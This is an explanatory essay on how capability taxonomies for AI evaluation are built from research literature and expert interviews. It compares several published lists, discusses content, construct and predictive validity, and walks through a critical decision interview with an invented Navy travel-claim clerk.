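# Building capability taxonomies for AI evaluation from expert interviews

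## What a capability taxonomy is and what it is for

A capability taxonomy is an organised list of the abilities that tasks require, such as planning, judging evidence or estimating quantities. Each ability has a definition that distinguishes it from similar ones. People who evaluate AI systems use these lists to decide what to test and to explain why a system succeeded or failed. The entries can come from published research on human cognition, interviews with people who do a job well, or both.

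Test results need explaining because most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule that produce a percentage. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, call such scores descriptive but not diagnostic. A language model that fails a reasoning question may have reasoned badly, lost a fact from earlier in the text, or failed to combine abilities it can use well enough separately. The score is the same in each case, even though each problem would need a different fix. A list of capabilities also makes gaps visible. When Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers on language models under 14 broad capabilities, six of the capabilities each appeared in fewer than 2% of the papers.

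### Tasks, performance and capabilities

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines a task roughly as a specified problem that requires producing a certain kind of output from a certain kind of input. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) adds that a task consists of many instances. If the task is solving mazes, each maze is an instance, and a system's performance on one maze is its average result over repeated attempts, such as the share in which it gets out. A capability is the underlying property that explains the performance a tester observes, such as the largest size of maze the system can reliably solve. If the tester switches to smaller mazes, the average score rises but the capability does not change.

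Maze size is unusually easy to measure. Most entries in a taxonomy are constructs, such as working memory or mathematical reasoning, which testers can't observe directly and must infer from behaviour. Constructs are legitimate, and gravity is one too, but Burden warns against mistaking an abstract name for a concrete thing. A construct belongs in a taxonomy when people mean the same thing by it and the tests for it are sound.

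According to the conditional analysis, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something when it tried. This account comes from the philosophy of human ability, and Burden's usage broadly follows it. "Reliably" rules out lucky successes. "When it tried" means that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, which doesn't require assuming that a language model has intentions. A tester can check this by changing the input. A model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything gets 23 + 34 right but fails the check, because it also replies "57" to 24 + 34.

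Under this account, a system that fails with one prompt but succeeds reliably with another has the capability, and the first prompt did not bring it out. The account sets no threshold for "reliably", which has to depend on what is at stake. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input also changes the task, so the tester has no harmless rewording to try. The account does rule out concluding from one wrong answer that a system lacks a capability. The error may come from unstable output, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misparsed the reply, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a wrong answer on a single item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

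Propensities, which are tendencies towards some kind of behaviour, such as extraversion, do not belong in a capability taxonomy. More of a capability never makes success less likely, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats the two separately for this reason.

### Same average, different failures

Suppose two models take a ten-item test on expense claims. Five items require finding a detail in a form, and five require judging whether a claimed total is plausible.

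| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a detail (5 items) | 5 right | 2 right |
| Judging a total (5 items) | 2 right | 5 right |
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Expected score on new work, nine-tenths of it judging totals | 46% | 94% |

On six of the ten items, one model is right and the other is wrong, which is the most possible when both score 70%. Someone who knew only the averages would expect either model to get seven in ten answers right on new work, but could not predict which three it would get wrong. Sorting the items by what they demand lowers the forecast for Model A to 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 40%, or 46%. Five items per group are far too few for a real estimate. The forecast also depends on the grouping, so the table would be misleading if the errors actually depended on the length of the form.

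Sorting items is harder when an item draws on several abilities. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which ability is missing, but statistical models can help separate the two over many items.

Real models do differ in this way. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines. Any two models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. That range includes questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so the share that only one model got right is smaller. Yang and Wang conclude that the differences are systematic, because the prompts were fixed and the models' outputs involved no random sampling.

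However, systematic differences need not be differences in capability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on reworded versions of the same questions. The rewording typically changed average accuracy by 5% or less, and never by more than 7.3%, but many individual answers changed. Some of the disagreement between two models may therefore depend on how a question is phrased, which a list of capabilities would not explain.

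A system's capability profile is its estimated level on each capability in a list. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the profiles of different AI systems had much the same shape, with language near the top and action planning near the bottom, and differed mainly in overall level. If this is generally true, broad capabilities may explain which items are hard for every model better than they explain why two strong models miss different ones.

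### Three lists for one job

*Potential Automation of Feature Analysis Using Commercial Off-the-Shelf Software and Tools* (Koenig, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works through a small office task in the US Navy, in which a personnel specialist, roughly a human-resources clerk, reviews a sailor's travel claim for reimbursement. A list of tasks for this job would include "review a travel claim" and "update a service record". Such a list is easy to write and a supervisor can check it, but by itself it gives no reason to expect that someone who does one task well will do another well.

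For the travel claim, Koenig and colleagues list analysing information, documenting information and interacting with computer-based information systems as demands of the task. Subject experts helped define each one. A capability is the ability to meet such a demand. These demands recur in other work. For example, jobs across the Navy involve documenting information, so a weakness at it in one job is a reason to look for the same weakness in others.

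A list of failures might include approving an impossible total, copying the wrong date, and paying the same receipt twice. The list records what went wrong but not why. A clerk could approve an impossible total after misreading a receipt, or because they didn't know what such a trip costs.

Failure labels are also hard to apply consistently. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), an automated inspector and human reviewers labelled 32 responses to Bengali and Chinese versions of two word problems. The inspector applied the label "Collapse" to 27 of them, while two rounds of human review applied it to 4 and 8. On one response, a reviewer described the defect exactly (the model had counted 702 puppies in the total and then assumed that none of them had spots) but still did not record a Collapse, so the disagreement was over what to call the fault, not whether it was there. These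 two problems account for much of the disagreement in the study, so they are worse than the average case.

Even a good capability list for the travel claim would not show whether a system could replace the clerk. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) distinguishes competence at a defined task from suitability for a job.

### Origins in job analysis and expert systems

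Psychologists were listing human abilities long before language models existed. From the 1950s, the American psychologist Edwin Fleishman gave people large batteries of tests, looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well, and built a taxonomy of human abilities from the results. Raters use Fleishman's ability scales to judge how much of each ability a job needs, with familiar activities marking points along the scale. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations, uses 52 abilities in this tradition and rates the importance and required level of each ability for each occupation. A 2018 list of career-readiness features, which Koenig and colleagues reprint, still uses Fleishman's terms "time sharing" and "flexibility of closure", the ability to pick out a known pattern from distracting material.

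The interviews also have roots in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which were programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosing infections. To get the rules, programmers asked specialists how they reached their decisions. This was slow because specialists could often do more than they could explain. The difficulty helped prompt cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide during a task. AI evaluation uses the same kind of interview to help work out what to test a machine for, rather than to put an expert's knowledge into it.

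### From expert to conclusion

A statement such as "this model is weak at estimating" is the result of many steps, and any of them can go wrong.

Building a taxonomy usually starts with the research literature, which supplies candidate abilities so that the researcher doesn't have to depend on what a few experts happen to mention. Most of that literature is about people, so a list drawn from it alone would leave out any cognitive processes that only AI systems have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds its own list from this literature, expects AI systems to have such processes. The researcher then interviews people who do the job. They may leave out abilities they use without noticing. For example, a clerk who sees at a glance that a hotel bill is too high may never think to mention estimating.

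The researcher then codes the transcripts, attaching a short label to each relevant passage, and merges the labels into a list of distinct capabilities. Two coders can read the same passage differently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the scale of this problem. Its 29 expert reviewers classified 445 articles that introduce benchmarks, and a second review of 46 articles gave an average agreement of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those reviewers worked from finished articles and ready-made categories, which interview coders often lack.

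A panel of experts can then rate the draft list. In a Delphi panel, the experts rate the entries separately, see the group's answers, and rate again. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the list if it comes from shared training. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* makes the general point that indicators may agree because they share a bias or a convention.

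These middle links turn a loose idea into a definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) call this step systematization in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They think machine-learning researchers tend to skip it and go straight to the test.

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their test items from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% took some. Such items can be a poor test of a capability. For example, questions from a calculator-free mathematics exam use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can do arithmetic with larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the capability. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

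The last link is the claim about the model, and the usual mistake is to claim more than the evidence supports. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That score is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence of expert human reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

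### Content, construct and predictive validity

Psychologists use the term "content validity" for how well a list or test covers what it is meant to cover. An ability can drop out of the list between the literature and the panel, and the test items may then leave part of the list untested.

Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, quantify the second of these risks. They worked with school social workers who use chatbots to prepare questions for teachers. Six of the social workers helped revise a template of the people, observations and interpretations that a realistic prompt might contain, until they all agreed on it. A language model then generated test prompts from the template. Coverage is the share of the expected groups of factors that have at least a chosen number of examples, with partial credit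 for groups that fall short. High coverage means the test matches the template, but the template may still lack things the social workers forgot to include. Truong and colleagues note, however, that prompts which vary widely while missing parts of the template may be a sign that the template was too narrow.

Construct validity is how far a score reflects the capability it is named after. It depends partly on the definitions that the coding and the panel produce, but mostly on the test items and the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether solving the olympiad problems captures all components of reasoning and nothing else. Correlations provide part of the evidence. A score should correlate with related measures and, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), should not correlate with conceptually unrelated ones. If scores on an estimating test correlated with reading comprehension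 but not with other estimating tests, the test would be measuring reading. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

Predictive validity is how well a list or score forecasts performance on tasks not used to build it. It concerns the final claim, though an error at any earlier link can cause a bad forecast. For the travel claim, Koenig and colleagues describe checking whether people who score higher on the listed features do better on the whole task. If they do not, the list contains features that do not matter or lacks one that does. If good estimators turned out to review claims better, estimating should be added to the list.

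Burden wants every evaluator to keep predictive validity foremost in mind, because calling a system fit for use is a prediction about how it will behave later. But accurate predictions do not establish what a score measures. A test might predict success with travel claims only because the test and the job use the same familiar form. The prediction would then fail once the Navy redesigned the form.

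## Drawing capabilities from the research literature

Making a first list of capabilities from published research means choosing which publications to read, pulling out the constructs they discuss, and deciding which constructs to keep, merge or drop. Most of the remaining definitions describe people, so they need rewriting to refer to something a tester can observe a model doing. All of these steps take judgement. Five lists made for AI since 2019 draw on overlapping research but range from 9 to 18 main entries.

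### From textbooks to a codebook

Fang and colleagues built their list in four phases. In the first, they collected candidate capabilities from textbooks and handbooks of cognitive psychology and neuroscience, looking for constructs that recur across books, such as attention, memory and reasoning. This is a cautious start because it favours well-established constructs.

In the second phase, they sorted the candidates into provisional groups, and ten research assistants searched Web of Science, an index of academic journals, for influential theories and published tests from the previous 50 years. The results helped them sharpen the definitions and the boundaries between groups, and also supplied subskills, the narrower abilities within each group.

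In the third phase, Fang and colleagues decided which constructs to keep by asking whether each was distinct from the others, whether it mattered for language models, and what role it played in thinking. They dropped fine motor control because nothing a language model does corresponds to it. They split language into semantic competence, which covers the meanings of words, sentences and longer passages, and pragmatic competence, which covers meaning that depends on context, as in hints, irony and politeness. They included moral reasoning and cultural competence, which psychologists do not always treat as separate domains, because people now use models for morally sensitive questions and in many cultures. The final list has 14 domains and 91 subskills.

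Fang and colleagues also arranged the domains in three layers. The bottom layer contains perception, attention and memory. The middle layer contains the two language domains, reasoning, emotion, and theory of mind (working out what others believe, want and intend). The top layer contains metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), social reasoning, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning. They placed each domain according to how early the ability appears in children and which other abilities it depends on. When these criteria conflicted, they gave more weight to the second. For example, moral reasoning is above theory of mind because judging an act often requires knowing what the person meant to do.

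In the fourth phase, they rewrote the definitions to apply to models and turned them into a codebook, a set of labels with rules for applying them. For example, they redefined "moral motivation" as consistency between the principles a model states and what it does under pressure, which a tester can check. The codebook also helps prevent papers about the parts of a model's machinery that engineers call "attention" and "memory" from being mistaken for papers about the capabilities with those names.

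Some definitions have not been fully rewritten for language models. One subskill of perception is still the conversion of physical input into "neural activity", and a subskill of social reasoning comes with a remark about frontal-lobe dysfunction. The definitions under cultural competence mention a "service user" and "clinical or professional integrity", which suggests that they came from research on health and social care. Fang and colleagues' general rule for such cases is that annotators should count only what they can observe in a model's behaviour. But annotators who have to ignore part of a definition must guess what the rest means for a language model, and test writers would have the same problem.

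### Mapping 15,934 papers

Fang and colleagues tried out the codebook on papers from four large AI conferences held between 2023 and 2025. Three language models independently labelled 31,505 papers. A majority vote settled the labels where the models agreed well enough, and a fourth model decided the remaining 8,583 cases. About half of the papers, 15,934, studied the capabilities of language models and went into the analysis. Semantic competence was a central subject in 3,551 of them and creativity in only 75.

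More surprisingly, Fang and colleagues found that papers studying a domain directly tended to cover the same subskill. In each domain, they calculated the share of these papers that covered the most common subskill, and the median across the 14 domains was 97.9%. Of 722 papers on attention, 99.3% dealt with selective attention, the ability to ignore distractions, but only 21.9% dealt with sustaining attention over time. All 100 papers on moral reasoning covered moral judgement, but only 11 covered acting on it. A capability list assembled from existing AI tests would probably have an "attention" entry that meant little more than ignoring distractions.

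Even when one subskill appears in most of a domain's papers, researchers may also study the others. In semantic competence, the most common subskill appeared in 91.4% of papers, but the next two each appeared in more than 84%. Some subskills, such as "feature extraction and pattern recognition", are also so broad that they fit almost any paper. That one appeared in 99.2% of papers on perception. The percentages also depend on how the models labelled the papers. Two cognitive scientists checked a sample of 50 papers and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70, but they labelled only domains, not subskills.

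The mapping can't confirm the layers either. Theory of mind and social reasoning appeared together in 62 papers, about 31 times as often as chance would predict. The codebook may explain some of that, since it lists inferring another person's perspective as a subskill of both. Even without that overlap, the count would show only which capabilities researchers study together. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not independently validate the dependencies they propose between capabilities. One test would be to train a model on theory of mind and see whether its moral reasoning improves more than it would after the same amount of unrelated training. Until someone does this, the layers are hypotheses about models based on evidence about people. An evaluator can use the 14 definitions without accepting the layers.

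### Ten faculties at Google DeepMind

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, lists ten cognitive faculties. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can match the full range of human cognitive abilities, so the list has to cover what people can do. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that each draw on several basic ones.

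The definitions describe what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. For instance, psychologists usually distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but that distinction concerns the human brain, so the DeepMind researchers ask only how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately.

The researchers left creativity out. People commonly call an output creative if it is new and good, but "good" is subjective and varies by field, and both qualities are arguably features of intelligent behaviour in general. They instead test some of the ingredients of creativity, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas, which they count as an executive function.

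### Cutting 82 human abilities down to 18

*CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities that psychologists derived largely from statistical analysis of test results. The theory has one general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *CDT* began with 82 narrow abilities.

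They first removed abilities that involve speaking, hearing, movement and other channels besides text, which left 33. Removing memory and speed left 24, and removing specialist knowledge, which their framework handles separately, left 13. They then added three abilities that matter for programming and following instructions: logical analysis, breaking a problem into parts, and grasping coding concepts in the abstract.

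Mo and colleagues made the last change after trying to use the list. Induction, the ability to find the rule behind a set of examples, applied to so many instructions that the label no longer distinguished between them. They replaced it with pattern recognition, concept abstraction and hypothesis generation, which brought the total to 18.

Some of these choices are hard to defend. Mo and colleagues dropped memory because models handle it differently from people, but that difference does not make memory unimportant, and the DeepMind definition covers it without assuming a human mechanism. They also removed abilities related to speed, yet 8 of the 18 final definitions still contain the word "rapidly". The definition of word fluency requires producing certain kinds of words rapidly, so a tester who followed it literally would still be measuring speed.

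Mo and colleagues had GPT-4o label each instruction with up to two of the 18 abilities. Two people reviewed 100 of these annotations and accepted 97.5% of the ability labels. However, they judged labels that came with explanations, which is easier than choosing from 18 definitions unaided. Their approval shows that the labels were plausible, but not that the 18 abilities are the right ones.

### The OECD's change of plan

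The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, held a workshop for psychologists and computer scientists in October 2020 because it wanted to compare AI with human skills in order to advise on education and work. Elliott reports in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* that the project team had hoped to pick one comprehensive taxonomy with suitable tests attached, but the experts persuaded them not to. Every test covers a few abilities, and its designers assume that test-takers have others. That assumption usually holds for people, and few tests for adults check common sense. An AI system may pass the same test without the assumed abilities, so evaluators have to check those directly and may need different categories.

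In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter that came out of the workshop, Hernández-Orallo lists 14 abilities, drawing on human mental abilities, research topics in animal cognition, the subject areas of a leading AI journal, and two earlier proposals for testing general AI. Hernández-Orallo keeps two abilities separate if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other.

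One advantage of the rule is that it does not depend on which abilities happen to go together in people. But "conceivably" is an easy condition to meet. We can easily imagine a system that can add but not subtract, and a taxonomy with a separate entry for every arithmetic operation would be too detailed. Hernández-Orallo also had to keep the number of abilities manageable, which must have been the reason for much of the merging.

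The OECD's current list, released as a trial version in June 2025, is shorter, with nine capability indicators. The OECD notes in its technical report that it left out a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* justifies the approach on the grounds that a modern economy contains thousands of distinct tasks but relies on relatively few basic capabilities, and that human abilities change slowly enough to serve as a fixed point while AI advances.

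A core group of 30 experts worked on the indicators and another 25 reviewed them. Each indicator has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that covers every aspect of the human ability. Where no suitable test existed, the experts relied on their own judgement. They placed the AI systems of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings are too old to describe current systems, but the scales may still be useful.

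### Where the lists agree

The table shows the nearest entries in each list.

| | Fang and colleagues (14) | *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (10) | Mo and colleagues (18) | Hernández-Orallo (14) | OECD (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | One domain | One faculty | Several entries | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Problem solving |
| Language | Semantic; pragmatic | Split between perception and generation | Reading, writing, several kinds of fluency | Comprehension and expression; communication | Language |
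| Memory and learning | Memory only | Two faculties | Neither | Memory; learning joined with abstraction | One indicator, with knowledge |
| Understanding others | Theory of mind; social reasoning; emotion | Social cognition | None | Mind modelling; emotion and self-control | Social interaction |
| Metacognition | One domain | One faculty | None | One ability | Joined with critical thinking |
| Creativity | One domain | None | Originality, several kinds of fluency | None | Creativity |
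| Physical action | None | Part of generation | None | Sensorimotor interaction; navigation | Manipulation; robotic intelligence |

All five lists cover reasoning and language in some form, and four of them cover metacognition and understanding other people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five lists draw on the same tradition of research on people. A capability missing from that research may be missing from all five lists.

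The disagreements matter when someone compares scores. Fang and colleagues place working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, under memory. The DeepMind researchers put it under executive functions because it also involves attention and sometimes reasoning. Two evaluators could give the same model different scores for "memory" because only one of them included tests of working memory.

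The 91 subskills of Fang and colleagues also have an unexpected gap. None covers arithmetic or estimating quantities, although the DeepMind researchers, Mo and colleagues and Hernández-Orallo all include some kind of quantitative reasoning.

### Are human abilities the right template?

The best argument for starting with human abilities is that psychologists have studied a wide range of them and already have definitions and tests for many. AI researchers have concentrated on a few capabilities, so a list drawn from their tests would be narrow. A human template also makes sense for questions about people. For example, a government that wants to know which jobs AI could affect needs to describe AI in terms that also apply to workers.

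Hernández-Orallo objects that human taxonomies reflect how abilities are distributed among people. They may group two quite different abilities only because the same people tend to be good at both, or separate similar abilities because different parts of the brain handle them. The DeepMind list has separate entries for understanding text in images, speech, and text given directly to the model. Separating the first two makes sense for people, because sight and hearing are different systems, but one entry might be enough for a model that converts all three inputs into the same internal form.

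The order of difficulty may also differ between models and people. Fang and colleagues use the term "ability inversion" for cases where models do well on advanced tasks but poorly on elementary ones. They cite 2024 research in which models that could handle multi-step reasoning were unreliable at counting. Later models may have overcome that weakness, but it showed that a model can succeed at tasks people find hard and still fail at tasks they find easy.

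Hernández-Orallo gives six reasons against using human tests on AI. One is that success on two tests used to mean that two different systems had each passed one. This reason is much weaker now that a single general-purpose model can attempt most written tests. Another, which still holds, is that developers can train a system on material that resembles the test, which makes its score weaker evidence of the underlying ability than a person's score would be.

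The human-based lists make some allowance for differences between people and AI. Fang and colleagues use human cognition to suggest candidate capabilities and hypotheses to test, but they do not claim that models think like people or develop like children. The DeepMind researchers expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI, and they point out that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers. They plan to add such abilities in later versions, and they want every faculty tested with both items that people find easy and items that people find hard. The OECD ordered the five levels of its scales by how hard they are for AI, so the scales do not assume that AI and people find the same things difficult.

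These replies address the objection that the lists assume a human mechanism, and the OECD's scales partly answer the one about difficulty. The objection about grouping is still open. A definition that refers only to behaviour can group two behaviours that a model performs unequally well, and a score for that entry would then average a strength with a weakness. Ability inversion is a particular problem for the layers of Fang and colleagues. Suppose a model plans well but fails at something planning is supposed to depend on. Either planning doesn't depend on it in models, or the planning test measures something other than planning. Settling which requires scores from many models on items that test the two abilities separately, rather than more reading in psychology. Until those scores are available, a human taxonomy is a good source of candidate capabilities but poor evidence of how they relate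 to each other in models.

### What the literature leaves out

None of these lists shows which abilities a particular task needs. A Navy clerk reviewing a travel claim might use several of the listed abilities, including attention, memory and reasoning, but these are useful in almost any office job. The lists don't show that the hard part may be noticing that a total is too high for the trip.

The OECD treats identifying the capabilities that occupations require as a separate piece of work. In 2026 it published a measure of the gap between the capabilities each occupation requires and those of current AI. The nine indicators alone could not have supplied the occupational requirements for this measure. Other researchers identify requirements by rating individual test items, as with the 18 rubrics of the ADeLe test battery, or by showing workers a list of 18 capabilities and asking which ones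 their tasks need.

Research on separate abilities also provides little evidence of how they combine. Elliott gives the example of language, where tests range from vocabulary and pronoun reference to an examination for manufacturing technicians that lasts several hours. In that examination, candidates build a component from technical drawings and discuss the work aloud. Good results on the vocabulary and pronoun tests would not show that a system could pass it.

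The DeepMind researchers partly allow for this with their composite faculties. They break problem solving into understanding the problem, finding relevant knowledge, setting sub-goals, planning and carrying out the plan. But they say the links between faculties and performance on real tasks still need evidence, and that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual work. In the travel claim, a system might read every receipt correctly, know the usual price of a hotel room and make no arithmetic mistakes, yet approve an impossible total because it never compared the bill with that price.

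## Interviewing experts about how they do a task

Researchers can find in the literature abilities that a task might require. To learn which ones it does require, they usually ask people who do the task well. Those people can't always answer, and some give plausible but wrong explanations. Interviewers therefore ask about particular pieces of work and infer the abilities from the answers.

### Who counts as an expert

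Chess players have ratings based on their wins and losses, but most jobs have nothing similar. Kahneman and Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that researchers who study skilled work usually rely on colleagues' opinions instead. If firefighters agree that a fire would have spread less under a certain captain, that captain counts as an expert. The agreement has to reflect results, such as how much the fire destroyed, and not just seniority.

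Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments that exposed errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for field studies of firefighters and others whose intuitions were often excellent. They had expected to disagree, but both concluded that people develop skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice with good feedback.

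An experienced fire commander's hunches about whether a building will collapse deserve some trust, because burning buildings usually give early signs of collapse and the commander has seen many fires. Long-term political forecasting lacks such early signs. Kahneman and Klein cite a 15-year study in which highly educated specialists forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

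Whether a Navy clerk meets both conditions depends on the office. Hotel prices and travel rules are fairly regular, but if auditors find errors months later and never tell the clerk, the clerk may learn little in twenty years about which approvals were mistakes. When choosing whom to talk to, an interviewer should ask how people find out that they were wrong, as well as how long they have worked there.

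A job title doesn't show that someone is expert at the task either, because people can be expert in one part of a job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein think this is the norm. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Candidates' confidence in their own judgment is little help, since it often depends on how consistent their information is rather than on its quality.

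An expert with poor judgement might describe their own work accurately, but the resulting list would contain the abilities they use to do the task badly.

### Varying school, employer and role

People who trained at the same school have often learned the same terms and official reasons for what they do, so they may leave out the same things. People with the same employer share its forms and software. If every clerk in the sample used a program that added up the receipts, none would have much reason to mention arithmetic, and the list would be wrong for an office without the program.

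Roles can differ greatly even within one operation. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* breaks down vertebroplasty, in which a surgeon injects cement into a damaged vertebra. It lists 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Surgeons and nurses had 18 in common, but anaesthetists shared only 5 with either group. A researcher who interviewed only surgeons would have missed most of the anaesthetists' work. For the travel claim, it would be useful to interview an auditor as well as clerks, because auditors see the claims that clerks should have rejected. AI researchers may know how a system fails without ever having reviewed a claim, so interviews with them serve a different purpose.

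There is no agreed number of experts to interview. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) interviewed three surgeons, citing research from other fields in which two to five experts were enough. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically calls for more than 15, though interviewers can also stop at saturation, when further interviews add nothing new. With either number, the results could be misleading if the experts are too alike. Sullivan and colleagues recruited all three surgeons from their own institution and acknowledge that others might have given different results.

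### A critical decision interview, step by step

The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis that grew out of Klein's work with firefighters. The expert recalls one real incident, and the interviewer goes back over it several times in increasing detail. The clerk and the answers in the example below are invented.

The interviewer first reads the travel rules, to avoid spending the interview on things the clerk could look up. The interviewer then asks for an incident in which the clerk's experience made a difference: "Can you think of a claim that a newer clerk might have got wrong?" The clerk remembers returning a claim for a three-night trip because of the hotel bill, and tells the story once without interruption.

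Next, the interviewer repeats the story back as a timeline, and the clerk corrects it. The clerk opened the claim, matched the receipts to the itinerary, stopped at the hotel bill, looked up the usual rate, phoned the sailor and sent the claim back. Putting the events in order often exposes a gap. If the clerk's first account went straight from opening the claim to phoning the sailor, the interviewer would ask what happened in between.

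The interviewer then looks for decision points, the moments when the clerk could reasonably have done something else. Stopping at the hotel bill is one, because the clerk could have approved the bill and moved on, though stopping may not have felt like a decision. Klein and two colleagues had expected fire commanders to choose between two options, but found that they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed likely to work. So asking "Which options did you compare?" would invite the clerk to describe a comparison that never took place.

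Starting with cues is safer. When the interviewer asks what they noticed, the clerk says the bill came to $900 for three nights in a small town. When asked what else could explain it, the clerk mentions a conference that week or a colleague's room on the same bill. When asked where a new clerk would have gone wrong, they say a beginner would have checked that the receipt matched the form and then approved it.

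These answers suggest at least two abilities: judging whether an amount is plausible, and thinking of innocent explanations for an odd one. The interviewer inferred both, since the clerk named neither. The first inference could be mistaken, because the clerk may have remembered that hotel's rates from an earlier claim. To help tell judgment from memory, the interviewer can ask, "Would you have noticed in a town you had never dealt with?"

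### Incidents, thinking aloud and direct questions

Two common alternatives are to have experts talk while they work, and to ask them directly which abilities the work needs.

| | Critical decision method | Thinking aloud | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the expert does | Recalls one real incident | Does the task while talking | Describes the task in general |
| Sample questions | "What did you notice just before you stopped?" "What else could have explained the bill?" "What would a new clerk have missed?" | "Review this claim and say whatever goes through your mind." "Please keep talking." | "Which abilities does a clerk need to review claims?" "How much does estimating matter?" |
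| Main strength | Reaches rare and difficult decisions | Captures thoughts before the expert forgets them | Quick, and easy to repeat with many people |
| Main weakness | Depends on memory, and passes over routine work | Misses steps that have become automatic | Answers may come from a training course or job description |

The best-known example of asking experts about incidents involves nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report that the nurses could not at first describe how they knew, but identified a range of cues when researchers went through specific incidents with them. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, so a list built only from the literature would have missed them. A few were the opposite of the signs of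 infection in adults, and a list borrowed from adult medicine would have got these backwards. Nurses at another hospital later confirmed the findings, so the cues are unlikely to be peculiar to one ward. Comparing infants' records would better test whether the cues predict infection.

People tend to remember incidents because something unusual happened, so a sample of incidents can miss the abilities that make ordinary work go smoothly. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* avoids this by showing anaesthesia experts charts of complex but normal situations, with several tasks under way at once, and asking how they would manage. The answers are easier to compare because every expert comments on the same situations, but the experts are describing what they would do rather than something they did.

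Direct questions work better when they concern one step at a time. "What skill does checking the hotel bill require?" gives the clerk something definite to think about. In the EAES-SAGES framework, interviewers go through a surgical operation in order and ask, for each step, about good and bad performance, errors the expert has seen or made, and the skills required. The framework allows three to six months for this stage.

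### How much experts leave out

Two small studies of surgeons give an idea of how much experts omit when they describe a task. In the first, Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons, all recognised in their department as outstanding teachers, demonstrating a colonoscopy to junior doctors. They told the surgeons to think out loud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. One researcher then went through the recordings with each surgeon in a structured interview, and used the answers to write a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decision points. (The article gives the number of decision points as 14 in one place and 16 in another, but the printed list has 16.) The table shows how much of the two lists each surgeon had covered while teaching.

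| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained well enough to show how to do them | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

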